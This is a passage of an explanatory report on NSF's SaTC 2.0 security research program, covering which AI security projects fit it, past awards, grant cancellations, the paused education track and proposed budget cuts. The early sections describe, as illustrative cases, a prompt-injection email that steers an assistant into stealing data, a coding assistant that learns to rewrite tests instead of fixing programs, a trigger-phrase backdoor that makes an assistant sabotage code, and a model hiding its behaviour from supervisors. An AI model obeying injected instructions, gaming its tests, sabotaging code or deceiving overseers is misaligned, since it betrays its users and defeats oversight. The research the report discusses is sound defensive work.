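A project to defend against it fits SaTC 2.0 well. The notion of trust is the user's confidence that the assistant will act only on the user's own instructions. The attacker wants to steal data and can write an email, but cannot change the model or the user's request. To meet the third requirement, the team would need a defense that works for many models and applications, not a filter for one product. To meet the fourth, the team would test the defense against attackers who know how it works, and measure how many legitimate tasks it prevents the assistant from doing.

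Such general defenses are feasible. In 2025, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich and collaborators built one called CaMeL, which controls how an agent reads and acts on data. It resisted nearly all known exploits, according to *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that supports Tramèr's work.

### Case two: a model with the wrong goal

The second case has no attacker. A company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its programs pass their tests, and the assistant learns to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the programs. Researchers want to know why models develop such unintended goals and how to detect them.

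SaTC 2.0 is probably the wrong program for this study, although this is an inference from the text because NSF does not discuss a similar case. The study is about whether a system does what its makers intended, which is closer to reliability than to security, and it involves no one who intends harm. NSF would most likely point the team to another computer science program.

The wording also allows the opposite view. NSF says "particularly" in the face of malicious intent, which doesn't exclude other cases, and it lets applicants describe a specific risk instead of an attacker. It also refers to "malicious or deceptive" threats without saying that the deceiver must be human, so a team could argue that a model that hides its behavior from its supervisors is a deceptive threat. A reviewer might accept that, but the argument relies on a few words in a document otherwise written with human attackers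 in mind.

Adding an attacker would make the project a safer fit. If someone had tampered with the training data so that the assistant sabotaged code whenever a certain phrase appeared, the project would be about a backdoor, a standard subject in AI security. Much of the technical work could stay the same, including monitoring the assistant and searching for hidden goals. Whether an AI safety project belongs in SaTC 2.0 may therefore depend more on the threat it describes than on its methods.

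### What NSF has funded

Titles of research proposals under the new rules must begin with "SaTC 2.0: RES", but public grant listings do not appear to include any award with that prefix. NSF's six-month target for deciding on the first round passed around the end of March 2026, so timing alone does not explain the absence. The call remains open, and its next target date is January 25, 2027, according to the government's listing, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)*.

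The closest examples are awards under the old rules, which have "SaTC: CORE" in their titles. One of them, *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks*, deals with the first case above. It runs from October 2025 to September 2029, with researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Duke University. They plan to study the attacks systematically and develop ways to prevent them, detect them and trace their source. They will also release their code as an open platform with a tutorial. The project is in the Medium class, so its total budget is between $600,001 and $1.2 million.

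A second CORE award, *Improving the Security of Large Language Model-Assisted Coding*, went to Zhihao Yao and Iulian Neamtiu at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. It is a Small project, which limits its budget to $600,000. Language models sometimes write code that leaves out a security check or contains a mistake an attacker can exploit. The researchers analyze programs to make such code safer. The models' errors are accidental, so the award suggests that SaTC can fund work on unintended behavior if an attacker could later exploit it.

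NSF also funds AI security research outside SaTC's designations. It gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 for *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a project that runs from September 2025 to August 2026. The project includes a workshop on threats to AI systems and the risks of using them, followed by a paper that sets out a research agenda. By comparison, the early-career grant with the stop-sign example is $599,991.

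## How did researchers respond, and what has happened to the program since?

Researchers have published very little about SaTC 2.0. Universities passed on summaries of the solicitation, but individual researchers, the professional societies and the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments, do not appear to have produced any sustained critique. NSF does not appear to have published the number of proposals it has received.

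The summaries mostly restate the rules. Rutgers' *Funding Opportunity NSF Releases SaTC 2.0 Solicitation* (2024) covers who may apply, including two-year colleges and some non-profits, and how many proposals each person may submit. The Lewis-Burke Associates summary, posted by Wayne State University, notes that NSF had added "privacy" to the program's name. Such documents help faculty decide whether to apply, so there was little reason for them to cover whether NSF was right to remove the Transition to Practice category.

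This silence is poor evidence that researchers approved of the redesign. People who hope for a grant have reason not to criticize the funder in public, and the timing was bad for a debate about proposal categories. NSF released the solicitation about six weeks before a new administration took office in January 2025. By the first target date, in September 2025, the agency had changed its priorities and canceled hundreds of grants.

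Some researchers helped others apply. Adam Aviv of George Washington University, with Dana Dachman-Soled and Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland, organized the NSF/SaTC Aspiring PI Workshop (2025) for people who had never held a grant from SaTC or its predecessors. The draft schedule for December 15 and 16 set aside half an hour for the program and what was new in 2.0. Most of the rest was practice, including mock panels to review participants' short proposals. NSF sponsored the workshop, which was six weeks before the second target date.

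The 2026 meeting of SaTC investigators was the obvious place for grantees to discuss the redesign with NSF. NSF gave the University of Florida $50,000 toward organizing it, and it was planned for August 6 and 7 in College Park, Maryland, according to OpenGrants' *NSF Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2026 PI Meeting Organization*. One of the meeting's three stated benefits is "transitioning research into practice", which no longer has its own category in SaTC 2.0. No report or attendance figure seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

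### Education proposals stop

The EDU designation for education projects was the first part of the new design to fail. NSF said in its *SaTC Program Update* (2025), posted that July, that it was not accepting EDU proposals while it revised the designation. It promised an updated solicitation, with proposals due 90 days after publication. In late November 2026, the government's grants listing still showed the original solicitation, NSF 25-515.

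In a later notice, NSF called the change a pause and extended it to "education-related proposals". The notice does not mention a revision or the 90 days, and instead refers applicants to two other programs.

CyberAI Scholarship for Service is the new form of NSF's long-running scholarship program for future government security staff. Its scholarship track pays universities up to $2.5 million. Students who receive the money must work on AI or cybersecurity for a government organization for at least as long as their scholarship lasted. An innovation track offers up to $500,000, the same as the basic EDU limit, for new teaching in AI, cybersecurity or both. Teams developing an ordinary cybersecurity course can therefore still apply for funding through this track.

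SaTC 2.0 had offered up to $600,000 for research on how people learn security, and the replacement for that funding is less obvious. The other program in the notice, Computing Education Research, covers the teaching and learning of computing and AI at every level, so a study of how students learn to spot insecure code would compete with studies of how they learn to program.

NSF announced the first CyberAI awards on July 28, 2026. The funded projects are meant to teach students to use AI in detecting threats, responding to incidents and investigating digital evidence, and also to build AI systems that withstand attack. NSF called the program a "major expansion" of the older scholarships.

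However, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), published less than four months before the awards, proposed $21.71 million for the scholarship program, down from $72.05 million in the agency's fiscal 2025 plan. Even if none of that went to existing commitments, it would pay for fewer than nine scholarship awards of the maximum size. A 2022 law authorizes $90 million for the program in fiscal 2027, but Congress does not have to provide that amount.

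### Are teaching plans still allowed?

NSF has not said whether the pause covers the optional Transition to Education (TTE) plans in research proposals. The solicitation still listed the option in June 2026, and the grants listing still included it after its October update.

TTE still seems to be available, since it is a supplement to a RES proposal and NSF says the program itself remains active. But "education-related proposals" is vague, and NSF must have meant it to cover more than the EDU designation, which the same sentence already names. It would be safer for a team to ask the program staff before writing a TTE plan, since the plan is a small part of the budget and not worth risking the rest for.

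### The priorities of April 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities that applies to every NSF program. Under it, efforts to broaden participation in science must create opportunities for all Americans without favoring some groups over others. Research whose impact is limited to people with a particular protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fits NSF's priorities.

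In the guidance published with the statement, NSF (2025) also said it would not fund research to combat misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. NSF says it has no list of words to avoid.

If a proposal conflicts with these priorities, NSF can return it at almost any stage. The procedure is called return without review, but NSF also uses it for proposals that outside experts have already reviewed. Under SaTC 2.0, a returned proposal does not count toward a researcher's proposal limit.

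NSF applied the same priorities to grants it had already made. By April 21, it had canceled more than 400, as Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. One funded AI literacy work by Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, who had considered it her safest grant. NSF gave her no explanation, and she suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the reason.

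The official reason was that such awards no longer served program goals or agency priorities. NSF named diversity, environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects. It refused all appeals, arguing that there was nothing to dispute because it had not accused the researchers of wrongdoing, although grantees would have had more right to a hearing if it had alleged misconduct.

A union local representing NSF staff complained that the foundation had ended awards "with no visibility" for the public or for the officers who managed the grants, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). An anonymous source told the outlet that it was as though someone had "hijacked" the foundation.

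Some of the canceled work, whichever NSF programs funded it, was on security topics close to SaTC's. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, described a Rochester Institute of Technology project to build a tool to detect AI-fabricated videos and photos. Other grants concerned ways to evade censors in China.

NSF 25-515 was less exposed to the rule on misinformation than its predecessor because NSF had already left the word out of the research topics in December 2024. But the solicitation still invites work on whether digital content is authentic, which would cover deepfake detectors, and some of that work could overlap with research on misinformation. A detector for cloned voices in bank fraud would probably be safe because it doesn't involve political speech, but one for election videos might not be, even if it used the same method.

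### How many SaTC grants did NSF terminate?

There is no reliable published count. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 terminated or frozen grants, with about $3 billion unspent, but combines NSF with the much larger National Institutes of Health. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026), written for Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cancellations, reported that NSF had not updated its own public list since June 2025.

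Counting terminated awards with "SaTC" in the title would give a rough figure, but it would miss related grants without the label. The count would also need to exclude grants that were later reinstated. In June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that it had ended by form letter, and NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions. NSF did not extend the awards' end dates to make up for the lost months, so researchers had to request extra time separately.

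Newer disruptions are even harder to count because suspensions are not final decisions and so do not appear in public grant records. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025, and a court had restored them. Ross interprets the suspensions as a new tactic against a university whose faculty had won in court. That fits the sequence of events, but NSF has not said so.

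### The participation plan that remains

The solicitation still requires larger computing projects to have a Broadening Participation in Computing (BPC) plan for involving underrepresented groups. The government's listing, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)*, still included this requirement after NSF updated the listing on October 5, 2026.

Applicants therefore have to satisfy two sets of instructions. NSF can return a proposal that lacks a BPC plan or has one that conflicts with the 2025 priorities. Under those priorities, any outreach or recruitment must be open to all Americans. Investigators may direct some of it at a particular group only as part of a broader effort.

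Suppose a team with a $900,000 project wants to run a summer programming camp. A camp only for girls would break the newer rule. A camp open to every student in the county, advertised through schools, libraries and a girls' coding club, appears to satisfy both rules. The team could also focus on rural students or those from poorer families, since NSF allows outreach based on geography and income as long as it isn't an indirect way of selecting by race or sex.

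The plan's goal is harder to write because NSF has not explained whether departments may still aim to raise the share of women among their students when the activities are open to everyone. The 2024 rules call for a goal backed by local data, and raising that share would have been the obvious choice for many departments.

NSF may find it difficult to abandon broadening participation altogether. The solicitation cites an instruction from Congress to develop talent with "particular emphasis" on groups and regions that have not fully participated in science. That instruction does not oblige NSF to require BPC plans, though, and NSF's support for them has weakened in at least one respect. It has archived *Broadening Participation in Computing (BPC) Supplemental Funding*, a letter that offered extra money to holders of medium and large SaTC grants, although the offer may simply have expired.

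The solicitation's concern for people who suffer most from cyberattacks is also hard to reconcile with the new priorities. NSF 25-515 lists the "amplification of inequalities" among the dangers of an insecure cyberspace and singles out harms to vulnerable groups. NSF still accepts studies of people with a protected characteristic if the characteristic is intrinsic to the research question, the work fills an important gap, and its purpose is not to broaden participation in science. NSF's example is technology for people with disabilities, so a study of why blind users struggle with security warnings should qualify. A study of online harassment of one ethnic group is much less certain to qualify.

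### A smaller budget, if Congress agrees

NSF's recent budget requests make it hard to tell how much funding SaTC receives. The fiscal 2023 request had a chapter on the program, but the table of cross-agency priorities in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* has no line for it. The fiscal 2027 request has no SaTC chapter among its agency-wide investments, though its list of acronyms still includes SaTC.

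The requests for the four directorates that run SaTC 2.0 give some idea of the pressure on it. These are the figures in the NSF request for fiscal 2027:

| Directorate | Fiscal 2025 plan | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (CISE) | $932.72 million | $346.27 million | -62.9% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | $1,548.25 million | $515.28 million | -66.7% |
| STEM education | $1,197.00 million | $427.68 million | -64.3% |
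| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | $150.00 million | None | -100% |

If SaTC's expected $60 million a year shrank in line with the computer science directorate, about $22 million would remain. That would fund about 28 awards at $800,000 each, the average implied by NSF's original forecast of 75 awards. NSF also estimates that it would fund 7 percent of research proposals across the agency, down from 18 percent in fiscal 2025.

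Closing the social science directorate would weaken the part of the redesign that NSF emphasized most, its attention to people and institutions as well as machines. NSF would move affected staff elsewhere, along with continuing grants that match the administration's priorities. AI research would do better, though its total funding would still fall by about a third, to $655.23 million. NSF lists "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity" among the subjects it wants to support.

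The request is only a proposal, and Congress rejected a similar one the year before. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked to cut computer science funding by 65 percent from its fiscal 2024 level. Congress instead gave NSF as a whole about 3 percent less than in fiscal 2025 but more than twice what the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The Coalition for National Science Funding (2026), a group of universities, businesses and scientific societies, has asked Congress to reject the 2027 cuts too.

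Money from Congress does not guarantee new grants, however. In May 2026 Ross called the flow of new NSF awards a "trickle". An agency-wide slowdown could help explain why public listings show no awards under the new RES designation.

A dispute over overhead adds to the uncertainty. In May 2025 NSF tried to cap what universities may charge for overhead, such as buildings and administration, at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. A federal court struck down the policy, but NSF said in guidance that July that new awards would carry a clause applying the cap if the agency later won the right to use it. At a university that normally charges 55 percent on all direct costs, about $426,000 of a $1.2 million SaTC grant would go to overhead, compared with about $157,000 under the cap. NSF says it might reduce the total award if a team could not justify spending the difference on research.

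### The position in December 2026

SaTC 2.0 is still open under solicitation NSF 25-515. The government's listing gives the original $60 million but no expected number of awards. It also still presents the EDU designation as open, although NSF is not accepting EDU proposals, so someone who read only the listing could spend weeks preparing one.

No successor to the SaTC 2.0 solicitation appears to have been published, but NSF has been redesigning its funding elsewhere. Jamison (2026) reported in *NSF Unveils $1.5B in New Funding Opportunities for Science, Engineering Research* that NSF announced 12 new opportunities worth more than $1.5 billion in August 2026. Researchers can request up to five years of support under them where the science justifies it, a year more than SaTC 2.0 allows. NSF has also merged 14 programs in mathematics, one of the fields that contribute to SaTC, into a single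 solicitation, according to Granted AI's commercial grant listing, *NSF Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0) Program*. SaTC has so far kept its own solicitation.
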